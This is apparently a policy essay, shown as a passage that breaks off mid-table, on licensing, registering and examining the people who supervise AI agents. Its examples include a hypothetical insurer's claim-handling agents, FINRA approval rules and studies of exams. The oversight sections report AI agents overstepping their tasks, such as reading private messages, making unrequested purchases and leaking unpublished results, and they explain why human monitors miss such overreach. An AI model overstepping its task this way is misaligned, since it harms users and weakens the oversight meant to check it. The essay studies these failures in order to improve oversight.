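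Rohit Chopra, who runs California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said in November that licensing requirements in fields such as medicine and banking still apply when a business uses AI (EconoTimes, *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules*, 2026). His agency had announced in August that it would examine whether companies were using new technology to provide medical or other professional services without the required licenses. The agency is considering going to court, but Chopra named no company.

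This gives an inspector an easy first question, such as whose license covers the diagnoses an app makes. If nobody's does, she may not need to show that the diagnoses were wrong. But the question helps only where the law already reserves the work for license holders. It may also push companies to hire a doctor who lends them a name, like the doctors in the Medicare brace scheme. A state that wants to prevent this has to ask both whether a doctor covers the diagnoses and how many each doctor covers.

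The main objection to relying on a firm's license is that regulators are reluctant to take it away. If the FCA shut down a large insurer over its night shift, the closure would hurt far more customers than the 400 with bad rejections. Fines are easier to impose, but a company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Mills makes this point himself, and sees the senior managers' regime as one of the things that stop firms from doing so. The usual reply is therefore to hold both the firm and a named manager responsible, which puts the manager's career at risk along with the company's money. Regulators can also impose something between a fine and closure, such as barring the insurer from using agents for rejections until it fixes the problem.

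Authorization also applies only to the regulated sector, so a retailer can run 400 agents that refuse refunds without the FCA's permission. Even in finance, it leaves gaps. Around 26 percent of the UK adults surveyed for Mills's review trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply. Mills recommended adapting the regulatory boundary, which only Parliament can move. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review the boundary within three to six months of his report, which came out in July.

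### Licensing the AI as a provider

Some people want to license the AI itself, and they have made the most progress in medicine. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir, has written a model bill for state legislatures. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* presents the bill as an alternative to the bans and heavy restrictions it sees in California, Colorado and Illinois. The institute hopes licensed AI would ease doctor shortages and lower costs.

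In a memo on the bill (2026), the institute proposes regulating the service instead of the code. AI is now either a tool for doctors or a product for patients who pay cash, because insurers cannot pay an unlicensed provider. The bill would create a new type of licensed provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", and require it to carry insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover.

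A version of the bill posted by the Iowa Legislature defines the provider as a "corporate or legal entity", so the license would belong to the company whose product treats people, not to the agent itself. Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa this year failed. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model laws among state legislators, has posted a draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, with the same type of provider. The draft will become council policy only if the council's members and board approve it.

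The physician Azra Bihorac describes the latest version, from September, in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The most autonomous systems could diagnose and prescribe without a person supervising each case. A new company would get a two-year provisional license, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide on the provisional license within 90 days, the company would get it automatically on its own sworn statement. Rules that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board chosen by the governor.

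An inspector could check the company's insurance and compare its patients' results with the human standard, which is more than anyone routinely measures for most doctors. She would find little supervision to inspect, because the bill doesn't require a person to look at each case. The company would have to name a physician as medical director, but under the bill this doctor would have no "per-se professional liability" for what the AI does. The director would have less of a duty than Cigna's doctors, who were at least supposed to have reviewed the claims they signed.

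Bihorac objects that a state can examine a physician, discipline her and make her explain a decision. Under the bill, she argues, the state could fine the company or revoke its license, but software would have made the decision, and the one doctor in the structure would be protected. She also notes that the bill warns against protecting doctors' economic interests, yet serves AI companies' interests by capping some damages for those in its test program.

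The institute replies that patients care about recourse and would have it, because the bill creates a provider–patient relationship, backed by insurance, when someone relies on the AI's treatment. In principle, the argument for licensing software is also better than the argument for licensing people. A doctor sits her exams once and may be worse 20 years later. A regulator can give an agent 10,000 test cases, repeat them after every update, and expect every copy of that version to perform about as well. The bill makes little use of this advantage, because a company's AI can treat patients for up to two years before it has to match a human.

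### The American Medical Association's narrower license

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, answered in October with its own framework, which Bihorac also describes. In it, the AMA says clinical authority for AI should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines it as permission for a system to do a defined clinical job and "not licensure to practice medicine". Under that approach, a state might let an agent renew blood-pressure prescriptions without making it a general medical provider.

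This version seems better, and it would transfer easily to insurance. A regulator could let an agent pay claims under $500 once it had proved accurate on old ones, but not let it reject any claims. The weak point is again a change of model, because "maintained through demonstrated performance" implies a new test each time, which somebody has to pay for and check. The AMA also represents the people whose work these systems would take over, so it has its own reasons to want narrow permissions.

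Two weeks later the AMA published a brief on who should be liable when clinical AI goes wrong. It bases each party's responsibility on its authority, its access to information, and its ability to prevent or reduce harm. Developers would answer for what they build, hospitals for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise.

Under the same test, most of the responsibility in the night supervisor's case would fairly clearly go to the insurer. She has the authority to refuse a rejection and the documents to judge it by, but her workload keeps her from preventing much. If the insurer gave her a manageable queue and she still approved everything unread, she would bear more of the responsibility. Supporters of licensing could accept this, since they also want a license holder to answer only for work she had time to do.

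In a discussion published by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, a Penn researcher proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. According to the discussion, current reviews look at the model, while the risk to patients comes from how somebody deploys it. The same model might be safe for renewing prescriptions in a clinic and dangerous in an emergency room, so an inspector would learn very little about either use from a certificate for the model alone.

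### Senator Warner's registry

Registration would demand less of an agent than licensing would. In June Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft covering agents that consumers appoint to act for them on online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the agents and the companies that offer them would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They would also have to act in the user's interest, protect the user's data, and keep real-time records of what they do. Platforms would have to give them access on fair terms. An agent that broke the rules could lose its registration.

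Warner's main aim is to protect competition by stopping big platforms from shutting out other companies' agents in favor of their own. But the registry would also give the FTC some of the tools FINRA has for brokers, including a list of who is allowed to act and a way to remove them from it. The draft asks the government's standards agency to identify technical protocols for checking an agent's registration and for granting limited permissions that a user can withdraw at any time. With those in place, a platform could turn away an agent soon after the FTC removed it from the registry. FINRA has no comparable technical way to block a broker and relies on firms not to employ people it has barred.

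An inspector could check whether an agent was registered, what its user had authorized, and whether its records showed it doing anything else. The inspector couldn't learn much about its competence, because registration, as DLA Piper describes it, involves no exam. Fraudulent companies could also register. But the FTC would regularly assess agents and take complaints, and it has to be able to identify an agent before it can act against it.

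The draft would not reach the travel insurer's fleet, which works for the insurer. It would cover a customer's agent only when that agent dealt with a large platform. The customer would supervise the agent. She could see everything it had done for her and withdraw its authority at any time, but if it made several hundred small decisions a month, she probably wouldn't read the records either.

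## Whether passing an exam changes conduct

No regulator seems to have required an exam for people who supervise AI agents yet, so the evidence on whether one would help comes from other occupations, mainly investment advising, medicine, midwifery and house repair.

### The 2010 change to the adviser exam

US brokers who want to sell investment advice have to pass further exams, such as the Series 66. Until the end of 2009, 80 percent of the Series 66 covered rules and ethics, including record-keeping, permitted fees and the duty to put the investor's interests first. The rest covered technical material such as capital market theory. In January 2010 regulators made the split equal, after calls for more technical training.

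*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of an exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. The data covered nearly 1.2 million brokers and advisers from 2007 to 2017 (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught*), and about one in 12 had misconduct on their record.

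One possible explanation is that the older group simply knew the rules better. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Can ethics be taught*, the three researchers tested this by looking separately at 18,754 cases of theft, fraud and deceit, which nobody needs an exam to recognize as wrong, and still found the difference. They concluded that studying for the older exam had changed what advisers thought was acceptable.

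Both groups had passed an exam, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without one. It is more useful for designing an exam than for deciding whether the law should require one. The versions also weren't randomly assigned. The researchers controlled for experience and other differences, but everyone in the older group had qualified before 2010, so they couldn't compare people who took different versions in the same year. The records also include only misconduct that somebody noticed, and it is much harder to notice that a supervisor approved an agent's work without reading it than that money is missing.

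The groups that the exam affected least matter most for agent supervisors. The exam had the most effect on the least experienced advisers and little or none on people who had already committed misconduct as brokers. According to Walsh in *Can ethics be taught?*, it often had no effect at firms where misconduct was common. Sutherland describes the exam as "priming" people early on. If he is right, supervisors should take the exam before their first shift, and a new requirement would do little for those who have been clicking "approve" for two years. It would probably do least at an insurer where everyone approves claims without reading them.

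If the result carried over in full and 40 of every 100 supervisors approved claims in bulk, an ethics-heavy exam would cut that number to 30. This estimate is optimistic because the exam wouldn't reduce supervisors' workload.

The researchers also found that after the scandal over fake accounts at Wells Fargo broke in 2016, its advisers who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave. Across the industry, advisers who had passed it were 6.5 percent more likely to leave firms where a major scandal was coming, and a scandal was more likely in the year after a wave of such departures. This gives some support to the idea that qualified people resist bad employers, although quitting is easier than refusing an order. A regulator with a register of supervisors could still treat departures as a warning. If six of an insurer's 21 supervisors left within three months, an inspector could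 visit without waiting for a complaint.

### What scores predict

An exam can also help by sorting people, even if they learn nothing from it. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal checked the records of 51,500 brokers who had failed the Series 63, a basic securities exam, at least once. They were 77 percent more likely than brokers who passed the first time to have a report of a felony or financial misdemeanor, and 55 percent more likely to have been fired, according to InvestmentNews' *Brokers' test failures raise red flag* (2014). The more than 3,000 who had failed at least three times had even more complaints.

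This is only a correlation, and weaker candidates may have ended up at worse firms. These brokers still qualified because regulators let people retake exams as often as they liked. BrokerCheck didn't show customers the failed exams, and FINRA said at the time that it had no evidence linking exam performance to competence.

The evidence for doctors is better. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covers 150,907 patients hospitalized in Pennsylvania with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, and the 1,744 physicians who treated them. When a physician's score on the medical licensing exams was one standard deviation higher, the patient's odds of dying in the hospital were 6 percent lower. About 27 of every 1,000 patients died, so the higher score corresponds to one or two fewer deaths per 1,000.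 Some of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that the exams work.

In the same study, physicians accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in deaths and hospitals for about 12 percent. If supervising agents works similarly, an inspector would learn more from how the insurer runs its night shift than from the exam scores of the people on it.

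The other result bears on the UK's choice to rely on employers' judgments. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained hospital doctors' ratings at the end of residency with their scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam, covering nearly 7,000 doctors and half a million hospitalizations. High exam scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions among the doctors' patients, and the ratings predicted neither, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). ABIM runs the exam, so it has an interest in publicizing this result. Still, the exam predicted patient outcomes better than ratings from the people who had trained these doctors for years, which should worry anyone who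 wants to leave judgments of competence to employers.

### Midwives and home repairs

Some researchers have studied what happens when a government first requires a license. In the early 1900s most American women gave birth at home, with a doctor or a midwife in charge. Twenty-two states began to require licenses for midwives at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares changes in maternal deaths in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that hadn't, allowing for each state's own trend.

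Licensing midwives cut maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or about 50 deaths per 100,000 births. Because midwives attended only about 40 percent of births before World War I, deaths among their own patients may have fallen by about 18 percent. To check whether better hygiene in general could explain this, the researchers looked at deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, which didn't fall when the laws came in.

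Eight of the 18 states with usable data licensed midwives after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county officer, and those laws alone cut deaths by about 5 percent. Laws that required an exam did no better, but only five of the states had one, so the researchers could have missed an extra benefit of several percentage points. Laws that required graduation from a midwifery school may have done more, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell.

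Midwives mostly had to learn simple things. They had to keep clean, not use forceps, and call a doctor when labor went wrong. The effect was larger in cities, where officials by many accounts enforced the laws more strictly. A similar list for supervisors of agents could be very short. They would have to read everything before approving it, stop any agent that repeats an error, and know whom to call at night.

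Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, got a much less encouraging result from a website where people hire electricians, painters and other professionals. They used more than a million job requests and scored how strict each state's licensing rules were for each occupation. Under stricter rules, fewer professionals bid for a job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. Customers also hardly noticed licenses. A professional's chance of being hired didn't change when the site began to display their verified license, but it jumped after their first review.

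The researchers add that customers rate only what they can see, and that the data might miss rare but severe mistakes. For example, a customer could give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire ten years later.

These studies differ in their starting points. The midwifery laws introduced rules where there had been none, while the home repair study mostly compares strict rules with looser ones. An older study of dentists, which Anderson and colleagues describe, also compares stricter states with looser ones. Air Force recruits from the strictest states had no better teeth than other recruits, though there was evidence that basic dental work cost more in those states. Customers' ability to judge the work matters too. A homeowner can see a bad paint job and warn others, which the insurer's customers can't do.

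On both counts, supervising agents is more like early midwifery. But a midwife usually had sole responsibility for a birth, while a wrong rejection may come from the model, its instructions, the workload or the supervisor. So a basic requirement would probably help, though less than it did for midwives, and further requirements would mostly raise costs.

### Keeping an exam current

An exam's owner has to know what the job involves to keep the exam valid. On September 14, FINRA began surveying a sample of registered representatives by email about their responsibilities and job functions for the Series 7, according to its *Help Shape the Future of the Series 7 Exam* (2026). FINRA will use the answers to update the exam questions.

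New questions then need testing. One FINRA exam outline filed with the SEC describes 150 scored questions and ten unscored ones, mixed in at random so candidates can't identify them. In the outline for an older exam, the Series 62, FINRA said it would add questions on new rules "within a reasonable period" of their taking effect.

Exam owners also have to stop people from passing by memorizing questions. In 1989 FINRA's predecessor made candidates wait 30 days after a first or second failure and 180 days after a third. It wanted them to study the job instead of the questions they had just seen, and it needed time to investigate cheating. FINRA now has thousands of questions for its most popular exams and gives each candidate a small selection, so in June it told the SEC that it would cut the waits to 15 and 60 days.

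Of those who retook the Series 24, the principals' exam, after failing it in 2024, only 14 percent did so almost as soon as they could, and 52 percent waited more than 60 days. FINRA admits that it doesn't know how shorter waiting periods will affect pass rates. Its analysis covers careers, costs and cheating, but not whether people who pass on the fourth attempt behave worse later, as the Wall Street Journal's figures suggest they might.

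This process works tolerably well for brokers, whose job changes slowly. But if it takes a year to survey supervisors of agents, write questions and test them, the insurer may have replaced its model twice by then, and some of the questions would be about faults the agents no longer have.

A worse problem is that a survey records what people do now. If most supervisors spend the night approving claims they haven't read, they will report that approving claims quickly is the central skill of the job, and the exam will test it. A regulator would have to decide what supervisors should do and base the exam on that.

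A licensing body could split the exam in two. The first part would cover things that change slowly, such as insurance law, how to sample a large number of decisions and how to shut down a fleet. The second would cover current systems through short, frequent tests. The American Board of Internal Medicine offers something similar to doctors who don't want to sit an exam every ten years. They answer 30 questions a quarter, wherever they like, over a five-year cycle, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM*.

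### Exams that AI can pass

Doctors who answer questions at home could ask an AI model for the answers, and so could supervisors. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, and models have improved a lot since. The regulator would therefore have to hold the exam in a test center, which makes small, frequent tests much more expensive.

A supervisor of an insurer's AI agents is there to catch what they get wrong. If the agents can answer every question about policy terms, a supervisor who can do the same adds little. Exam questions that the agents would get right are therefore weak evidence of whether she can supervise them. Some knowledge is still worth testing from memory, such as how to stop the agents, since she may need it when the software is failing.

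Passing the exam does not show that an AI agent should be allowed to supervise other agents. A person's score is useful partly because it goes along with other traits, such as the patience to study a dull subject for 100 hours. A model can answer every question about the rules correctly without having any of those traits. It may also make the same mistakes as the agents it is checking, and the threat of losing its license would not deter it.

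Several organizations already sell private certificates in AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one for AI governance professionals, with a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, which laws and standards apply to it, and how a company should manage its development and use. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers one in AI auditing for people who already have an audit credential. These certificates probably suit someone writing a company's AI policy, but they don't require anyone to review an agent's recent work and identify what is wrong with it.

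### An exam in reading agents' records

FINRA's *Series 24 Outline* gives the exam's aim as measuring the "knowledge, skills and abilities" that principals need, but a written question measures mostly the first. Reactor operators already take tests in a simulator, and an exam for supervisors could work the same way. Candidates would sit at a copy of the software they will use at work and review real records, with the names removed and some faults added:

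- a rejection that cites a policy clause that doesn't exist
- a $4,000 payment split into ten to stay under the approval limit
- the same hospital bill attached to claims from three customers
- a note that the agent called a hotel, with no call in the log

In the first part, a candidate gets 120 decisions in two hours, 20 of them faulty. She could catch all 20 by refusing everything, so her score also has to reflect how many sound decisions she refuses. Psychologists use a measure called d′ (d-prime), which is z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound decisions refused), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A candidate who catches 16 faults and refuses five of the 100 sound decisions scores about 2.5. Another who catches 18 but refuses 25 sound ones scores about 2.0, because she caught two more faults but needlessly held up 20 more customers. A regulator that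 cares more about wrong rejections than about delays could give more weight to the share of faults caught.

The second part would test how she handles 480 decisions in an hour, far more than anyone can read. She might pause some of the agents, read the largest rejections first, or call for help, and she should leave the rest marked as unread. The software logs how long she had each record open, so she would lose most of her marks for approving things she hadn't looked at. This is much closer to the real problem on the night shift than any multiple-choice question.

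Luck would play a large part in the results. If the pass mark were 14 of the 20 faults, someone who catches 80 percent of faults on average would fail about 9 percent of the time, and someone who catches only 60 percent would pass about 25 percent of the time. With 60 faults and the same percentage to pass, those risks would fall to about 2 and 7 percent, but the first part would take six hours at the same pace. The regulator could spread it over several days or repeat it every year.

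Such an exam is easier to keep current than a written one. Each new model makes its own mistakes, and insurers could send the regulator real examples every month.

Candidates still know that faults are coming, and one decision in six is faulty. On an ordinary night the rate may be one in 500, and the supervisor has been at work for hours. An exam can show that she is able to catch faults, but only her record at work can show whether she usually does. FINRA runs similar practice exercises for firms, including a "decision simulation" in September about a security breach at a vendor, but these are training events that nobody passes or fails.

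### A trial of examined supervisors

Regulators rarely test whether an exam improves the work, and FINRA didn't when it required algorithm developers to take one. A proper trial of an exam for AI agent supervisors would be fairly cheap, because researchers could plant mistakes that should be rejected and count how many each supervisor stops.

A trial could recruit ten insurers with 21 newly hired supervisors each. Within each insurer, a lottery would assign seven supervisors to no exam, seven to a multiple-choice exam, and seven to the simulated night shift. All of them would get the same paid study time. Over three months, someone who doesn't know which group each supervisor is in would plant 50 faults among her ordinary decisions.

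A trial comparing supervisors who took an exam with supervisors who did not would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of planted faults they catch. This estimate assumes that supervisors' results vary with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, and it uses the usual formula for comparing two groups, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 21² ÷ 10². If the true gain were only five points, the trial would need four times as many people.

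Candidates who fail should still work through the trial, under closer supervision. If the insurers removed them, the examined groups would look better because the weakest people had gone, and nobody could tell whether the others had learned anything. Sorting candidates and teaching them may both be worthwhile, but they support different policies. If the exam only sorts people, insurers need to test many more applicants than they hire, whereas if people learn from it, the regulator should spend its money on the study material.

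The trial should also run at two workloads, say 60 and 480 decisions an hour, with another 210 supervisors for the second. The adviser study gives some reason to expect that the exam would help at the lower workload and do very little at the higher one. If so, the regulator should reduce the workload first, since otherwise it would spend money examining people who have no time to use what they learned.

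## How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose the travel insurer's 400 agents take 20,000 actions in an eight-hour day while five supervisors are on duty. Each supervisor is responsible for 4,000 actions and has 7.2 seconds for each if she never takes a break. That is about the pace of the night supervisor's 480 decisions an hour.

Supervisors could read a sample instead. If the five of them read a random 2 percent of the actions, each reads 80 a day and has six minutes for each, which is enough to compare a hospital bill with the policy. But if 20 of the day's actions are seriously wrong, the sample contains 0.4 of them on average. Even if the supervisors recognized every bad action they read, they would find none on two days out of three, and on average they would catch one every two and a half days while 49 others went through.

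A sample is better at showing that a whole fleet has gone wrong. If a new model made 400 bad rejections in a day, about eight would be in the sample, and someone would probably stop the agents that day. If the number of bad actions only rose from 20 to 40 a day, reviewers would find about 16 a month instead of eight, and they could need weeks to be sure that anything had changed. To stop half of the bad actions, the insurer would have to read 10,000 randomly chosen actions a day. At a minute each, that would take 21 supervisors on duty instead of five.

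### What people catch in a few seconds

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went further than anyone had asked, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action. They took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action, and blocked 60 percent of the actions that went too far.

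This test was easy in that more than a third of the actions were overreach and the whole day took a few minutes. But it was also unfair, since some people may have been happy with the extra actions. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent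 after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to want the humans to do badly. The testers were also working on practice projects, where a disaster would not have affected them. But the claims supervisor is in a similar position, because a wrong rejection costs the customer money and doesn't cost her anything.

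The automated check blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the check missed, so adding human review after it would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips requests for the user's approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

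Some evidence suggests that experience helps. Anthropic has found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so they may be learning when to check on their agents. But interrupting an agent requires watching it, and someone supervising 80 agents can't watch each one.

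### Why attention and skill decline

Automation bias explains part of these results. Supervisors also see the agent's decision before forming their own opinion, which makes them more likely to agree with it.

Vigilance is a separate problem. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research finding that people who watch for a rare event miss more of them as the event gets rarer and the watch gets longer. People also check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. At the insurer, one action in 1,000 is seriously wrong, so a supervisor who reads 500 an hour sees one every two hours on average. A better model could halve the errors from 20 a day to ten, but if the share that supervisors catch fell from 60 percent to 20 percent, eight a day would still get through to customers.

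When an agent fails, someone who has only been monitoring it is slower to notice and needs time to work out what happened before stepping in. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes this point about officers, and adds that explanations from the system can make people rely on it even more.

Supervisors may not notice when they miss an agent's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent wrote code with a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They spent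 an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

A regulator therefore can't set a workload by asking supervisors whether they feel in control. Keyboard activity would be a poor guide too, because participants would have looked more idle in the tasks where they found the defect. They went without typing for 62 percent of the time in those tasks, compared to 43 percent when they missed it.

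Two other results from this experiment bear on licensing, though the groups were small. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. This gives some support for testing supervisors more on the subject the agents work on, such as travel claims, than on using agents. An obvious failure also made people more alert, but only briefly. They found half of the hidden defects in the task right after an obvious failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between.

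Loss of skill is harder to study because it takes years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able she is to take over when it fails. No study seems to have measured this in people who supervise agents, though one person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that his or her coding skills were "getting rusty". The insurer's first supervisors probably handled claims by hand for years, but their successors may never have done so. The insurer could have each supervisor decide a few claims a week before seeing the agent's answer. That would keep her in practice, and the disagreements would show where she or the agent was going wrong.

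In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from these findings that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who approves an agent's work all day has less occasion to seek evidence or reason through a case, which are the abilities oversight needs. Developers also train models on people's reactions, so careless approval could reinforce the behavior that caused it. The researchers still support human oversight, but they want developers to build in pauses and displays that help people understand what an agent is doing. They also want firms to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognize fatigue, and maintain their knowledge of the work.

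If they are right, a license is least reliable for the people who have held it longest. Someone who scored well in 2026 may be much worse after two years of approving claims, and the register would not show it. Retesting would help, but most of what they recommend is up to the firm and the developer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) supports this with a list of what makes people miss warning signs: poor screens, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. An exam can address training and a penalty might improve motivation, but the firm controls the rest.

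### People running several agents or robots

Few studies measure how many agents a person can handle. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 people wrote software with several coding agents at once. They ran 3.25 agents on average with a new monitoring tool, about one more than without it. One participant preferred the old setup, partly because the tool led to "not thinking as hard".

*GURU* (2026) describes field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. That person's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

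Three and 100 can both be right because the jobs differ. The programmers, most of whom had little experience with parallel agents, had to understand the code each agent was writing. Robots that mostly operate on their own need less attention. A limit on the number of agents therefore makes sense only for a particular kind of work, and it has to allow for busy periods as well as the average workload.

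The number also depends on the AI model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76 percent reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. If the insurer switched to a model with similar accuracy but a review rate higher by the same amount, its supervisors would have 1,920 more actions to read each day. At a minute per action, it would need four more supervisors.

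### FINRA's cuts to mandatory approval

This year FINRA started removing some of the approvals its rules require from principals. One of the changes is partly a response to AI.

A brokerage's principal must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. Retail communications are written messages, such as advertisements, that go to more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days. In Regulatory Notice 26-14, published in July, FINRA (2026) proposed letting each firm decide which categories need approval in advance. The firm would consider factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message recommends an investment, and who prepared it. If it didn't review everything in advance, it would have to train its staff, check that they followed its procedures, and keep evidence of this.

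One reason FINRA gave is that the old distinction between fixed and interactive posts no longer fits social media. Another is that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because AI can produce them quickly and in large numbers. Firms would remain responsible for every message, and could use AI tools in their reviews if they vetted, tested and monitored the tools.

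The notice also has data on what a principal's approval achieves. Between 2023 and 2025, firms filed 172,898 retail communications with FINRA after first using them, and a principal should have approved each one. FINRA's staff found that 10 percent broke the rules. Among the messages that new firms had to file before use in their first year, 69 percent broke the rules. These figures don't show how many bad messages principals stopped, and firms have to file only certain kinds. But they show that reviewers who have passed an exam still let many violations through, even at the volume of messages that people produce.

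The proposal isn't in force. Comments closed on September 11. FINRA said in its October agenda that it was reviewing them and expected to file a rule with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027. The SEC can then take up to 240 days, so principals will probably have to approve these messages for at least a few more months and perhaps into 2028.

The second change took effect on November 16. An investment adviser often buys shares for many clients in one order and then tells the broker how to divide them. An adviser who waits to see whether the price rises can give the winning trades to favorite clients, which is known as cherry-picking. A principal used to have to approve instructions that arrived after the day of the trade. On September 2, the SEC agreed to drop that requirement.

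Volume was a smaller part of this case. FINRA estimated that only about 1.5 percent of allocations arrive late, but at a busy firm that can still mean many approvals a day, each of which interrupts an automated process. In its filing, FINRA (2026) also argued that the approval did little good. A principal sees each allocation for the first time and has to judge it "in isolation", while cherry-picking shows up only as a pattern over many trades.

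Similarly, if three customers send in the same hospital bill, each claim may look fine to the night supervisor, and she would have to remember the other two to see the fraud. Software can compare all the bills in seconds. However, FINRA's change relies on firms' general duty to supervise, the adviser's duty to clients, and inspections, and doesn't specifically require anyone to look for cherry-picking patterns. A regulator that dropped approvals for AI agents could require a search for patterns instead.

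In both cases, FINRA responded to approvals that had become too slow or too numerous by reducing the number of approvals. It did not propose that firms hire more principals to keep up. People who cite FINRA as a model for supervision minimums should take this into account.

### Limits set in advance

If nobody can read every action, supervisors could decide beforehand what the agents may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the philosophical case for this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at monthly totals, she won't find out until too late that the agent has been mentioning unpublished results to journalists.

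One proposal is for the supervisor to write an agenda before the agent starts, with rules, values and conditions under which it must stop and ask her. The agent works within the agenda, and afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's reasons and revises it. A manager does something similar with a human secretary, but the secretary also picks up unwritten rules from colleagues and can ask when unsure. The agent can't be relied on to do either, so the supervisor has to write more down.

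The travel insurer's agenda might allow agents to pay claims up to $500 but require them to ask before rejecting a claim over a missing receipt and to stop if rejections in any hour are double the usual number. The last rule would have caught the 400 bad rejections early.

Baum and colleagues see writing rules for an agent and inspecting its results as a complement to intervening during the work. They list four ways this can fail: the supervisor may write the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not follow them, or the supervisor may not inspect the results properly. They also think the supervisor should have to answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

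In Yan's experiment, people who wrote such rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. The rule-writers, a third group, chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach actions that the assistant asked about. People who reviewed each action let through 40 percent. Having written rules may have made the rule-writers feel safe, though Yan didn't test that. Some of them also joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized.

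Those people had a few minutes and no training. An insurer's staff could test draft limits on old claims before using them, so they should do better. Anthropic's data is also somewhat encouraging. Users approve 97 percent of single requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. People seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

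### What the license would then attest

Many people in the industry would say that nobody should work at the 7.2-second pace. They think software should handle the ordinary cases and send supervisors the exceptions. Suppose the insurer has a filter that flags the 400 most suspicious actions each day, and these include 80 percent of the bad ones.

| What the five supervisors read | Actions | Time for each | Bad actions among them |
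|---|---|---|---|
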